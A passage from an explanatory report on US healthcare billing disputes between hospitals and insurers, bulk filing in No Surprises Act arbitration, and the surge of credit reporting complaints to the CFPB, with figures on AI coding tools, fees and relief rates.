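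The same article contains the best-known figures. It reports that AI may be linked to about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending, but it does not explain how the association calculated either amount. Wennberg and colleagues' brief includes neither figure and covers only inpatient claims, so the outpatient figure has no published method.

In September 2026 the association released another estimate, $942 million for 2023 to 2025. About 70% of this reportedly came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said there "may be an element of correct coding there" but thought upcoding more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M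 more*, 2026).

### Real illness or inflated coding

Doctors often record too little. Bobby DuPre, a medical information chief at the health system FMOL Health, told the Advisory Board (2026) that burned-out clinicians tend to write the minimum needed for a bill, which usually means level 3. A scribe that records the whole visit may show that it deserved level 4 or 5, in which case the higher bill corrects an old underpayment.

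The association's strongest counterexample is anemia after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays in three years, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One Blue Cross insurer then audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria.

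Shawn Stack of HFMA objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat this anemia with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion does not prove the diagnosis wrong. This is a good objection to the transfusion figures but not to the audit, which compared the diagnosis with the patients' charts. However, the audit's result cannot be applied to other hospitals, because the insurer chose an extreme case and did the checking itself.

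Both sides could also be right about the same patient. The association notes that software can derive a secondary diagnosis from a single laboratory value. A new mother with a low blood count may have anemia, so the code may be correct even though nobody treats the condition. The insurer then pays a price meant for patients who need extra care. In that case the hospital has been honest, and the price tier needs to change.

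The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospitals are treating sicker patients, partly because easier cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But this index is the average payment weight of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill, so it would also rise if patients were no sicker and hospitals had coded them more intensively.

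Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the billing process. Physicians who don't know which hospitals use AI could review a random sample of charts and check each added diagnosis against test results and every kind of treatment, including iron. Trilliant points out that an auditor could also use scribes' recordings to compare what the doctor and patient said with what the clinic billed.

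Researchers can also compare records from facilities with different incentives. *Too Sick to be True* examined nursing homes when Medicare announced that their payments would depend more on recorded diagnoses. The homes began to list 0.83 more diagnoses per claim than hospital trends predicted, an increase of about 7%. A payment rule can therefore raise coding intensity without AI, so studies of AI need a comparison group subject to the same rules.

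### How insurers have responded

Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna Better Health, a Medicaid insurer, does similar reviews. The American Hospital Association complains that such programs often cut payments without looking at the medical record and that insurers frequently reverse the cuts on appeal. Insurers also use claim edits, which are automatic rules that reject or change a bill when, for example, two codes do not belong together.

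Insurers also seem to be checking smaller bills. Sheila Augustine, who directs patient financial services at Nebraska Medicine, told HFMA that insurers used to review claims of around $100,000 in advance and now review much smaller ones. This fits with review becoming cheaper, but it is one manager's impression.

The trend in the initial denial rate, the share of claims that insurers refuse when they first receive them, is less clear. HFMA cites data from Kodiak Solutions, whose software hospitals use to track their revenue, showing a rate of 11.41% in 2024 and 11.65% in the first eleven months of 2025. But in May 2025 Kodiak had put the 2024 rate at 11.81%, which would make 2025 a decline. The two 2024 figures differ by more than the reported increase, so the overall rate can't show that insurers became stricter.

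The data are also limited to Kodiak's clients, which grew from about 2,100 hospitals to 2,300 between its two yearly reports. They include claims that insurers denied as duplicates or for wrong information. There is no national count to check them against, because federal rules do not require commercial insurers to report denial rates (employercoverage, 2026, *Insurance denial rates increased in 2025*).

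Denials for clinical reasons relate more directly to the dispute over severity. Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* reports that these rose from 2.4% of claims in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, while hospitals' success rate in overturning them fell from 42.7% to 42.1%. For inpatient claims, the clinical denial rate rose by more than 12%. Matt Szaflarski of Kodiak says that insurers are paying simple claims faster and that the hard ones are getting harder. The clinical figures are better evidence of a stricter response by insurers than the overall denial rate, but they cover only two years and come from one company.

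Denial rates can also exclude downcoding. Brad Tinnermon, a finance executive at Kaiser Permanente, told HFMA that insurers sometimes move a stay to a lower-paying diagnosis group without showing it clearly in the payment notice. Kaiser sees this more often than outright denials and has to search its paid claims to find it.

### The hospitals' case and the expected savings

Hospitals say that insurers automated first and that hospitals are catching up. Dennis Laraway, the Cleveland Clinic's chief financial officer, says in Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers* that hospitals are "chasing this a bit" because insurers control the money and keep changing the rules. Insurers initially deny more than 15% of the clinic's claims, but less than 2% remain denied after appeals. Laraway takes this to mean that most of the fight is a waste for both sides.

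Hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses, so they benefit when their members look sicker. The American Hospital Association cites a federal advisory commission's 2025 estimate that coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers. This weakens insurers' standing to complain about hospitals' coding, but it doesn't show whether hospitals' bills are accurate.

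It is harder to tell which side spends more on AI. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, estimated that health systems spent about $1 billion on healthcare AI in 2025, outpatient providers $280 million and insurers only $50 million (Roy and S K, Reuters, March 2026). Yet UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026. Menlo's survey may leave out much of what insurers build for themselves.

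Each side expects to save money:

| Who expects the saving | Expected saving from AI |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Nearly $1 billion in 2026 |
| Humana | More than $100 million over a few years |
| HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded US hospital chain | About $400 million in 2026 |
| McKinsey's estimate for insurers generally | $970 million for every $10 billion of revenue |

These forecasts cover much more than billing disputes, including customer service and clinical paperwork. Some of the savings could benefit everyone, such as a doctor spending less time on notes. But if software helps a hospital collect another $1 million from an insurer, the insurer loses $1 million and the health system as a whole saves nothing. As in the contest over a $1,000 claim, a gain one side expects from better software may also disappear once the other side has it.

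Payers expect AI to raise costs at first. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, said in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term but save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The consulting firm PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 health plans, and nearly 70% put AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) notes that PwC ranks causes by how far they depart from past trends, so AI is the fastest-moving pressure rather than the largest.

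### A loop, or two trends at the same time

There is decent evidence that denials lead hospitals to buy AI. HCA's chief financial officer, Michael Marks, described its tools as a response to "growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers". That could be a convenient justification, but Rush University System for Health in Chicago gives a more specific account. One insurer began asking for more medical records and denying more claims as medically unnecessary, so Rush built a program to deal with the requests and denials. These denials then fell, as did some of the insurer's requests, by 25%. If the program caused the drop, automation reduced this dispute rather than escalating it.

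The evidence that hospital billing software drives insurer payment review is weaker. Insurers say that aggressive coding makes them check bills more closely. Centene's chief executive, Sarah London, complained that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection. But insurers have a reason to cut payments whenever medical costs rise, whatever the cause. In a San Francisco study, physicians with AI scribes had no more claims denied than their colleagues. The study ended before Cigna's policy began, however, and may have missed downcoding because it counted denials.

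Coding intensity was also rising long before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite studies that found hospitals billing for more severe illness from 2012 to 2016, although patients were no sicker, and a continued shift towards expensive stays up to 2019. An aging population and the 2021 rules for office visits also contributed to higher coding intensity.

Hospitals and insurers are clearly buying software in response to each other. This may create a loop in billing, in which AI raises the severity that hospitals code, insurers downcode the claims, and hospitals then code even more intensively. That loop is unproven, and its last step has the least support because no published study tracks hospitals' coding after an insurer starts to downcode.

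A loop could also work through prices, without any increase in disputes. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to cut their basic rates as coding rises, which would hurt clinics that had not adopted AI. Suppose every clinic averages $110 a visit. AI scribes raise the average to $115 at all but one of them, and the insurer cuts its rates by a little over 4% to bring its spending back down. The clinics with scribes again average $110, before paying for the software, while the clinic without one averages about $105. That clinic now has a strong reason to buy a scribe, even if its records were already adequate. Small practices and clinics that serve poor patients would be most likely to fall behind.

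The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a nationwide study of AI scribes and health spending, which could settle how much the tools raise bills. Testing whether insurers respond to hospitals' use of AI would require matching the dates when hospitals adopted it to each insurer's later decisions on similar charts. Cigna's downcoding policy offers a natural experiment for testing whether hospitals respond to insurers, because it began in October 2025 and affects some hospitals much more than others. If downcoding makes hospitals code more intensively, billed severity should rise faster after that date at hospitals where Cigna covers many patients than at those where it covers few.

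## What happened when arbitration of medical bills became easy to file in bulk?

Doctors and hospitals that have no contract with a patient's insurer have no agreed price with it. Since April 2022 they have been able to take many of the resulting disputes to federal arbitration, and have done so millions of times. CMS publishes the offers and the outcome for each dispute that an arbitrator decides, so these disputes are much better documented than those over prior authorization or downcoding.

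The process comes from the No Surprises Act, a 2020 law that protects patients from unexpected bills for emergency care, for out-of-network doctors at in-network hospitals, and for air ambulances. The patient pays an in-network share, and the insurer and the provider settle the rest between themselves. Either may ask for arbitration, but providers filed 99.9% of disputes in the first half of 2025, according to Hoadley, Watts and colleagues, in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*. (IDR, independent dispute resolution, is the official name for the arbitration.)

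### One dispute from first payment to award

Suppose an emergency physician treats a broken wrist and has no contract with the patient's insurer. The insurer's benchmark for the visit is $200. The law calls this benchmark the qualifying payment amount, and it should equal the insurer's median in-network rate in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The insurer first pays $180, in line with first payments in late 2025, which were typically about 90% of the benchmark.

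The physician's group has 30 business days to open a negotiation, which lasts another 30 business days. If the two sides don't agree, either has four business days to request arbitration, as CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) explains. Each side then names a price, and the arbitrator, a government-certified private company, must choose one of the two. This should discourage extreme offers, because an unreasonable offer is more likely to lose.

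Say the insurer offers $210 and the group asks for $630. These were typical winning offers in 2025, at 105% of the benchmark for insurers and 315% for emergency physicians, according to Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than...*. Each side pays the government an administrative fee, which was $115 until June 2026. The loser also pays the arbitrator, whose fee for a single dispute in 2026 was between $425 and $800. With an arbitrator's fee of $600, the group would end up with the following:

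| | Group wins | Insurer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the $180 already paid | $450 | $30 |
| Administrative fee | −$115 | −$115 |
| Arbitrator's fee | $0 | −$600 |
| Group's net result | $335 | −$685 |

Providers win about 85% of the time, so the group gains $182 on average. The insurer loses about $1,012 on average, since it usually pays the higher price and both its fees. It would lose less by paying the full $630 during the negotiation, which would cost only $450 more than its first payment. But an insurer that always did this could expect a request for $630 after every such visit.

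Staff time can turn the group's gain into a loss. When the government set up the process, it estimated that the two sides would together spend $857 on the paperwork for each dispute. If half of that fell on the group, it would lose about $247 by filing. A bulk filer is a firm that files disputes in large numbers, for itself or for clients. If it files thousands of nearly identical disputes, it can spend far less on each, so a dispute that would lose money for a small practice may be profitable for a bulk filer.

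For 90 days after an award, the group cannot take the same insurer to arbitration over the same or a similar service. Congress hoped that the two sides would use the award as a guide and settle similar bills themselves. Once the suspension ends, the group has 30 business days to file disputes over bills from that period.

### Far more disputes than the government expected

Officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year, or 22,000 including air ambulances. In 2025 there were more than 100 times as many.

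| Period | Disputes filed | Decisions won by providers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from April | 200,184 | – |
| 2023 | 679,317 | 81% |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 | 85% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,186,812 | 88% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,372,563 | 85% |
| First half of 2026 | about 1,750,000 | – |

CMS's yearly figures add up to 4.9 million disputes by the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4.8 million that Hoadley and colleagues counted.

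HaloMD, Team Health, Radiology Partners and SCP Health, all bulk filers, together filed 56% of the disputes in the first half of 2025. HaloMD files on behalf of other companies' doctors, while the other three are large physician or staffing groups. A filer can combine several services in one dispute, called a batch, so the ranking of filers depends on whether one counts disputes or services. Radiology Partners accounted for 30% of the services that arbitrators ruled on in 2025, more than any other filer. Yet it ranked fifth by number of disputes late that year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes*.

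Many disputes are ineligible for the federal process, for instance because state law covers them or because the 90-day suspension has not ended. Insurers challenged the eligibility of 42% of disputes in the second half of 2025, and arbitrators found 19% of all disputes ineligible, according to CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*. In the first months of the program in 2022, the ineligible share was 69%. Filers have therefore become either more accurate or better at getting past the eligibility check, but the remaining ineligible disputes still waste time for everyone involved.

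The arbitration process coped with the volume of disputes. About 430,000 were waiting in late June 2025, but over the next six months arbitrators closed about 77,000 more than providers filed. The median time to a decision fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2025. The government also kept adding arbitrators and certified the 17th in September 2026, as LaPointe (2026) reported in *HHS adds new IDR entity as surprise billing disputes surge*.

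Arbitration became expensive. Fees alone came to $844 million in the first half of 2025, nearly as much as the $885 million for 2022 to 2024 combined. Arbitrators awarded providers $14.85 billion in 2025, up from $4.08 billion in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Becker's *No Surprises arbitration payouts hit $15B in 2025 alone*.

Estimates of the added cost vary widely. Hoadley and Watts put it at $16.6 billion for 2025, counting awards above the benchmark, fees and staff time. They probably overstate the cost of staff time, because they apply the government's figure of $857 to every dispute, including those from bulk filers. The Employee Benefit Research Institute estimated that health plans paid an extra $8.39 billion, or about 63 cents for every $100 of employer plan costs (Atta, 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). The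 underlying records also contain mistakes. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), whose members benefit from the awards, says in *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026) that one award appears to be a telephone number. It believes more than $6 billion of the recorded awards are clerical errors or money insurers had already paid.

Patients may eventually pay some of the cost of arbitration through higher premiums. New York's health plan for state employees reported over $200 million in extra payments from arbitration and said they were a main contributor to a premium increase of nearly 10% in 2025, according to Becker's *No Surprises dispute volume grows 77% in one year*.

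### Winning because the other side did not respond

A default decision is a ruling for one side because the other did not respond or pay its fee in time. If only one party makes an offer and pays, the arbitrator must rule for that party, however unreasonable its price. In the first half of 2025, about 238,000 determinations (22%) were default decisions, and providers won 91% of them.

Insurers may have had too many disputes to answer. *Independent Dispute Resolution Process 2024 Data* (Hoadley, Watts and Baron) attributes this explanation to people in the industry. ACEP instead accuses insurers of not taking part in good faith, saying that in more than a third of cases they make no offer, or offer $0 or $1. Both explanations could be true. In the second half of 2025 the default share fell to 17% even though filings rose by 16%, so insurers were coping better, whether because of more staff,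 better software or CMS's clearer forms.

Defaults let a filer win without a good case, but they explain little of the providers' overall success. When both sides took part, providers won 87% of decisions in the first half of 2025 and 84% in the second. Excluding defaults would lower their overall win rate in the first half by only about one percentage point.

Anthem Health Plans of Virginia describes an extreme case in a lawsuit it filed against SCP Health and others in November 2025. It alleges that SCP Health submitted 954 disputes against it in one day and that 943 of them were ineligible. Anthem says it still lost 329 and had to pay $340,000 on top of its original payments, plus $182,000 in fees. If an employee needed 15 minutes to check each dispute's eligibility, checking all 954 would take about 240 hours.

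These figures come from Anthem, which has an obvious interest in them. If they are right, arbitrators accepted at least 318 ineligible disputes from that day, so the screening failed too. The 90-day suspension may also help explain such bursts, because bills accumulate while it lasts and a provider then has a limited time to file them.

### What is known about the software

There is very little public evidence of how much of this work AI does. HaloMD calls itself a health-technology company in its *News & Resources*, and HFMA describes it as a technology and administrative services intermediary, but neither description covers what the technology does. Hoadley and Watts cite reporting by the health news outlet STAT that HaloMD allegedly tells employees to move quickly through submissions without verifying that the required steps took place. If so, people were still doing at least part of the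 work.

Until November 2026, the federal portal consisted of web forms designed for one submission at a time (Vaidya, 2026, *Feds unveil portal to track No Surprises disputes*). At ten minutes per form, 954 disputes would take about 160 hours, or one day's work for 20 people, so the pace Anthem alleges would not require AI, although form-filling software would help.

Insurers use intermediaries too. Hoadley, Watts and Baron found that claims management companies handled at least a fifth of the cases resolved in the first half of 2024. The largest were MultiPlan (now Claritev), with 13%, and Clear Health Strategies, with 7%. There is no documentation of how far these companies automate their replies. The best-documented automation is in the government's portal, where CMS added checks that screen for duplicate and ineligible disputes.

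The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. HaloMD points out that 489,000 disputes arrived in the first 14.5 months, before anyone had capable AI agents. HaloMD accounted for only about 1% of disputes in 2023. It says volume exceeded the forecast because "the projections were just wrong." That is a fair point about the start of the program, when volume was already many times the forecast, but it doesn't explain why filings almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

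### High awards, low first payments or cheap filing

High awards give providers an obvious reason to file. When providers won in 2025, the median award was 445% of the benchmark. The top tenth of awards were at least 1,771% of it, up from 1,226% in 2024. HaloMD's median award was higher still, at 920% in the first quarter of 2025 and 835% in the second. Its win rate rose from 17% in the first quarter of 2023 to 84% in the fourth, and its share of disputes then grew to 10% in the second quarter of 2024 and 22% a year later.

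The way arbitrators are paid may push awards up. The provider gets the first choice of arbitrator, and arbitrators receive a fee for each eligible dispute but nothing for ineligible ones. In late 2025 one arbitrator, Island Peer Review Organization, ruled for providers in 99.4% of its disputes, with a median award of 601% of the benchmark. Another, Medical Evaluators of Texas, ruled for providers in 54.5%, with a median of 159%. The arbitrators that favored providers most also received the most cases.

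This could be a feedback loop, in which generous rulings attract more disputes and the income from those disputes rewards the arbitrators who made the rulings. The pattern alone doesn't prove it, because arbitrators may receive different kinds of cases and rarely explain their decisions publicly. Providers may also argue their cases better. CMS notes that insurers often base their offers on the benchmark, while providers often cite what the same insurer paid in the past or what other insurers pay under contract.

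Providers blame low first payments. ACEP says insurers keep the benchmark artificially low, partly by including "ghost rates", which are contract prices for services that the contracted doctors never perform. It also points out that a federal appeals court has found the method for calculating the benchmark unlawful. If the benchmark is too low, an award of 445% looks more excessive than it is.

Hoadley and Watts calculated that if the fair price were twice the benchmark, their 2025 cost estimate would fall by about $2.3 billion, or one seventh. The median award would still be more than double the fair price. The two also cite insurers' data suggesting that providers accept 76% of first payments and settle another 18% in negotiation, leaving about 6% for arbitration. Low payments may well cause many individual disputes, but they could explain the rapid growth only if payments had been getting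 worse. CMS began to publish first payments only with the data for the third quarter of 2025, so nobody can check this for earlier years.

Easy filing, whether through software or well-organized staff, helps explain how a few companies could file so many cases. But the same companies could use the same methods in state arbitration, and in Virginia they seldom did. Virginia's system handled 252 cases between May 2024 and May 2025, while the federal process received more than 34,000 from the state in roughly the same period. Providers won 45% of the Virginia cases, compared with 85% of federal decisions in 2024. Anthem attributes the difference to Virginia's stricter rules and to guidance from state officials.

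The two systems cover different health plans, so their case counts are not directly comparable. State systems can also receive many cases. Texas had more than 500,000 in its most recent reporting year, though the parties settled about two-thirds of them within 30 days. Providers won about 60% of cases in Washington, 66% in New Jersey and 81% in New York. Still, the Virginia figures suggest that cheap filing leads to very large numbers of cases mainly where filers expect to win large awards.

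Most of the escalation in prices has also come from one side, the providers. Their median winning offer rose from 320–350% of the benchmark in 2023 to 445% in 2025, while the insurers' median winning offer rose from 100% to 105%. Insurers have escalated in other ways, by challenging more disputes as ineligible and suing the filers.

### The insurers' and providers' lawsuits

Insurers filed the first of their lawsuits in December 2024, and by March 2026 Hoadley and colleagues were tracking nine. The insurers generally accuse filers of submitting large numbers of ineligible disputes to overwhelm the process and collect default awards. They call this fraud, and some also sue under federal racketeering law. In California, Anthem alleged that 55% of HaloMD's disputes were ineligible and that HaloMD deliberately bypassed the portal's safeguards.

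Judges have so far mostly sided with the filers. HFMA reports that courts dismissed the cases against HaloMD in California, Texas and Georgia, and Healthcare Dive's *Surprise Billing* reports that a judge also dismissed Aetna's fraud suit against Radiology Partners. These dismissals came before any trial, so they do not establish whether the disputes were eligible. Becker's *No Surprises Act under attack by payers* reports a different accusation from UnitedHealthcare, which alleges that Radiology Partners billed through an Arizona affiliate to make in-network care look out-of-network.

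Providers have sued as well, often because insurers lost in arbitration and did not pay what they owed. Nearly all courts that considered the question have held that the law gives providers no right to enforce an award in court. Providers can complain to CMS instead, and by September 2024 they had filed nearly 1,600 complaints about late payment. A bill in Congress, the No Surprises Act Enforcement Act, would raise the penalties for paying late. Insurers have launched an advertising campaign against it.

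### A lower fee and larger batches

The administrative fee started at $50 in 2022 and rose to $350 in 2023. It went back to $50 that August after a Texas court struck down the increase, then rose to $115 in January 2024. The government had proposed $150 in 2023 but eventually cut the fee to $15 for disputes filed on or after June 11, 2026.

The cut follows from how the government calculates the fee, which has to cover its spending on the process. Davis and O'Brien (2026), in *It's been served*, explain that officials raised their spending estimate from $100.2 million to $119.4 million, but raised their forecast of disputes by much more. With $15 from each side, about 4 million disputes a year would cover the cost. This method creates positive feedback, because more disputes lower the fee, which makes more disputes worth filing. The government also dropped a proposal to charge different fees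 for low-value and ineligible disputes.

The arbitrator's fee did not change, which limits the effect of the cut. A filer that wins 85% of its disputes and owes the arbitrator $600 when it loses can expect to pay an average of $105 in fees per dispute, down from $205. In the wrist example, the group's average gain before staff costs rises from $182 to $282. *Federal Agencies Finalize Long-Pending No Surprises Act IDR Operations Rule*, written by lawyers for National Law Review (2026), predicts that the cut will make arbitration more practical for low-value bills and large portfolios, and warns that it may increase volume. The government hopes the cut will help small and rural practices.

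Filings rose by about 10% in June 2026, when the fee was cut, but a single month cannot show what the cut did. MoneyGeek's *Federal Surprise-Billing Arbitration Drew 2.6 Million Disputes in 2025, Far Above Projections* gives CMS's count of 1,433,289 disputes from January to May 2026. Subtracting that from the 1.75 million for the half-year leaves about 317,000 for June, compared with 287,520 for May according to ASP RCM Solutions' *Audit & Enforcement Briefing*. The lower fee applied for only part of June, which also had one more working day than May, and volume had already been growing for years.

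The same rules change how providers can batch services. According to CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Operations Final Rules Implementation Timeline Guide* (2026), the changes apply to disputes whose negotiations begin on or after November 1, 2026. A batch can contain up to 50 services, twice the limit the government first proposed. The services can all come from one patient's visit, or they can share the same or a comparable billing code. In radiology, anesthesiology, pathology and laboratory work, they need only fall within the same range of codes. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Answered 6.3 Million Arbitrations With a $15 Administrative Fee* (2026) describes an example from the official guidance, in which a radiologist combines one patient's head scan with another's chest X-ray after two unrelated car accidents. The services must still involve the same insurer or the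 same employer's plan.

Batching spreads the fees over many bills. Suppose the emergency group combines ten wrist visits in one dispute, the arbitrator charges $1,125, and one side wins all ten. With the $15 administrative fee, the average gain per visit is about $369, compared with $282 for visits filed separately. The group also saves on paperwork.

The suspension after a batched dispute is now 30 business days, down from 90 calendar days. In its report to Congress, CMS said it was unclear whether the original suspension had reduced disputes. Volume rose every year despite it, but might have risen faster without it. The rule also gave the parties something new to argue about. Insurers object to 11% of disputes on the ground that a suspension is still running, but arbitrators find only about 4% ineligible for that reason. Providers complain that suspensions can overlap indefinitely, because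 a new award on day 89 starts another 90 days. One association of health plans says providers hide violations by spreading their disputes among different arbitrators.

Changes to the negotiation will take longer. Under the new rules, the parties must exchange notices through the federal portal, and the side that receives a notice must reply by the 15th business day. This would give CMS a record of who ignored the negotiation, which it currently lacks. But a side that gets no reply will still not be able to go straight to arbitration. The new portal opened in November 2026, but CMS does not expect to start adding the functions these rules need until spring 2027. Alex Lucas, a lawyer who advises insurers, calls the portal's features "improvements around the edges" in *Web portal aids transparency in no surprise billing disputes*.

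Negotiations that began in early November run until mid-December, so no disputes have been filed yet under the new batching rules. Once they are, the number of disputes will be a less reliable measure of how many bills are being contested. If a provider batches 50 bills that it would once have filed separately, the official count falls by 49, even though the insurer still has 50 bills to defend.

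## How did two financial complaint systems respond to bulk filing?

While the US government was making it cheaper to file for arbitration of medical bills, two agencies that handle complaints about financial firms were trying to discourage bulk filing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) added warnings and identity checks for everyone who complains. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service began charging firms that file on other people's behalf. The British results are easier to interpret because the ombudsman decides who is right, while the CFPB mostly forwards complaints to the company and publishes the company's own classification of its response.

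### How a credit report dispute becomes a code

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big US credit bureaus, keep files on most American adults. Lenders supply the data and use the files to decide who can borrow. A consumer who finds an error can dispute it with the bureau, which by law usually has 30 days to investigate.

Suppose a credit report includes a car loan that belongs to a stranger with the same name. The consumer sends a one-page explanation and a copy of an identity card. The credit bureau reduces the letter to a short code, such as the one for "not his or hers", and sends it to the lender through an electronic exchange called e-OSCAR. The bureau can also add a line of text and attach the documents. The lender's software often just compares the disputed entry with the lender's own records and, if they match, reports the loan as verified. But if the error came from those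 records, a match shows only that the bureau copied it correctly.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, says credit bureaus defer to lenders automatically, "like a judge who always rules for the defendant". TransUnion, one of the bureaus, had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021, according to the news organization ProPublica. If people had handled every item, each worker would have had about half a minute per item. TransUnion says it has since added staff but won't say how many.

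Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her ex-husband, and her credit score fell by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager said she was not responsible for it. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. In January 2026 she sued all three.

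The same procedure can also remove accurate entries. If the lender does not confirm an entry in time, the credit bureau has to delete it. A credit repair firm, which charges customers to challenge negative entries, can dispute everything on a report and hope that some lenders miss the deadline, much like winning an arbitration by default.

### Real errors or bulk filing

A consumer who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and gives the company up to 60 days for a final response. The CFPB received over 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 5.8 million, of which 5.1 million were about the three big credit bureaus.

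These totals count complaints rather than people. One submission can name up to four companies, and the CFPB counts a complaint for each. If everyone who complained about a credit bureau in 2025 had complained once about all three, the 5.1 million complaints would have come from 1.7 million people. The form has worked this way since 2017, so this way of counting cannot explain the growth by itself. But the CFPB has noticed people filing more complaints per session and returning to file more often.

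The CFPB blames credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that act for consumers, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. In a March 2026 report to Congress, quoted in WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026), it said "credit repair scammers" submit large volumes of duplicate complaints, many of them fraudulent.

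The National Consumer Law Center blames the credit bureaus. It cites a 2012 government study in which one in five consumers had a verified error on a credit report, and one in twenty had an error serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for one. At that rate, over 40 million people would have errors, so a small increase in the share who complain could produce millions more complaints. The center also points out that in 2024 companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints as possibly coming from an unauthorized third party.

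Both accounts have gaps. The center says more recent studies found similar error rates, so errors can explain why there are many complaints but not why the number has multiplied since 2019. Something must have made people more willing or able to file. The CFPB's explanation fits the growth better, but its own data offer limited support for widespread abuse. In 2025 companies returned about 63,200 complaints as coming from unauthorized third parties, about 1% of those the CFPB sent them. They returned another 469,800, or 8%, as suspected fraud, but a single credit bureau made over 90% of those returns. That company was either much better than its competitors at spotting fraud or much quicker to allege it. In 2022 the CFPB criticized the credit bureaus for using "speculative criteria" to identify complaints from third parties.

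These figures would miss credit repair firms that successfully pose as their customers, so the true share of bulk filing could be far higher. They also don't show how many complaints AI wrote. As with medical arbitration, AI did not start the growth. Complaints to the CFPB about all products nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI could have contributed to the later surge in credit reporting complaints. These rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

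The credit bureaus' replies are partly mass-produced too. CFPB staff identified nearly identical replies that a credit bureau had used more than 1,000 times (*Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints*, 2025). By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking over 50 days on average to respond.

### More people got relief, but a smaller share

A complaint ends in "relief" if the company reports fixing something, usually by changing an entry on the credit report. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. But the CFPB reports that the three credit bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

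The figures are compatible because the number of complaints roughly doubled. The total for 2024 comes from the National Consumer Law Center.

| The three credit bureaus together | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 2.5 million | 5.1 million |
| Closed with relief | 1.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Share closed with relief | 52% | 41% |

The combined share fell much less than Experian's because Experian accounted for little of the relief in 2024. If each credit bureau received a third of the complaints, Experian would have given relief about 170,000 times in 2024 and fewer than 17,000 times in 2025. The other two together would have gone from about 1.1 million times to 2.1 million. Much of that increase probably came from Equifax, since TransUnion's rate was falling by the second half of the year.

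The CFPB has also learned that companies used different definitions of relief, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. These differences can't explain a sudden drop within one company unless that company also changed its definition. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel. Experian did not answer ProPublica's questions about the decline, but says it investigates all legitimate complaints and that credit repair firms mislead consumers.

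ProPublica connects the drops to the CFPB's retreat from enforcement. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the agency to stop nearly all of its work, and it later froze investigations and dropped cases. Just before the change of government, Equifax had settled with the CFPB, paying $15 million and agreeing to legally binding reforms of its dispute process, including not automatically dismissing repeated disputes from the same person. Equifax faced the same surge of complaints as its competitors, often from the same people, and the relief it gave mostly kept pace.

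That makes Equifax a useful comparison, though it is only one company and the settlement did not specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB. Earlier, in 2021, all three credit bureaus mostly returned complaints without a substantive answer, but they began to address most of them after the CFPB published a critical report in 2022. Pressure from a regulator therefore probably affects how a company responds more than the volume of complaints does.

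Relief does not prove that the consumer was right. A credit bureau can delete an accurate entry because the lender did not reply, or because deleting it costs less than investigating. No independent body rules on these complaints, so a fall in the relief rate could mean a company is rejecting more valid complaints, more invalid ones, or both.

### Warnings and identity checks

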